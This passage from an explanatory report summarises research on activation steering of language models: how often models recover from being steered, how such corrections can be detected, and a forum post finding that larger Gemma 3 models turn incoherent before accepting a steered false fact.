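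A recovery rate of 3.8% is too low to explain most steering failures. Recovery could matter more in other models, since an instruction to get back on track raised the rate of attempted corrections from 7.4% to 31.7%. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards or away from harmful behaviour. An experimenter can detect attempted corrections by scoring the beginning and end of each reply separately and searching for phrases that retract earlier text. Stronger steering might suppress the corrections, but it could also make the whole reply incoherent.

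The range of steering strengths that change a model's answer without making it incoherent may be narrower in larger models. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Smaller models gave this wrong answer at some strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before giving it. The smaller models showed a similar trend on two other questions.

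This conflicts with the study in *Science*, which found larger models easier to steer. The tasks may explain the difference, because contradicting a well-known fact is harder than adopting a mood or persona. The post's author suspects that larger models recall facts redundantly across more layers, so a single vector cannot override them. Commenters suggested steering at more layers or using better methods. The experiment used simple contrast vectors and measured damage with only five programming questions, so we can't tell whether the limit comes from the models or the method.
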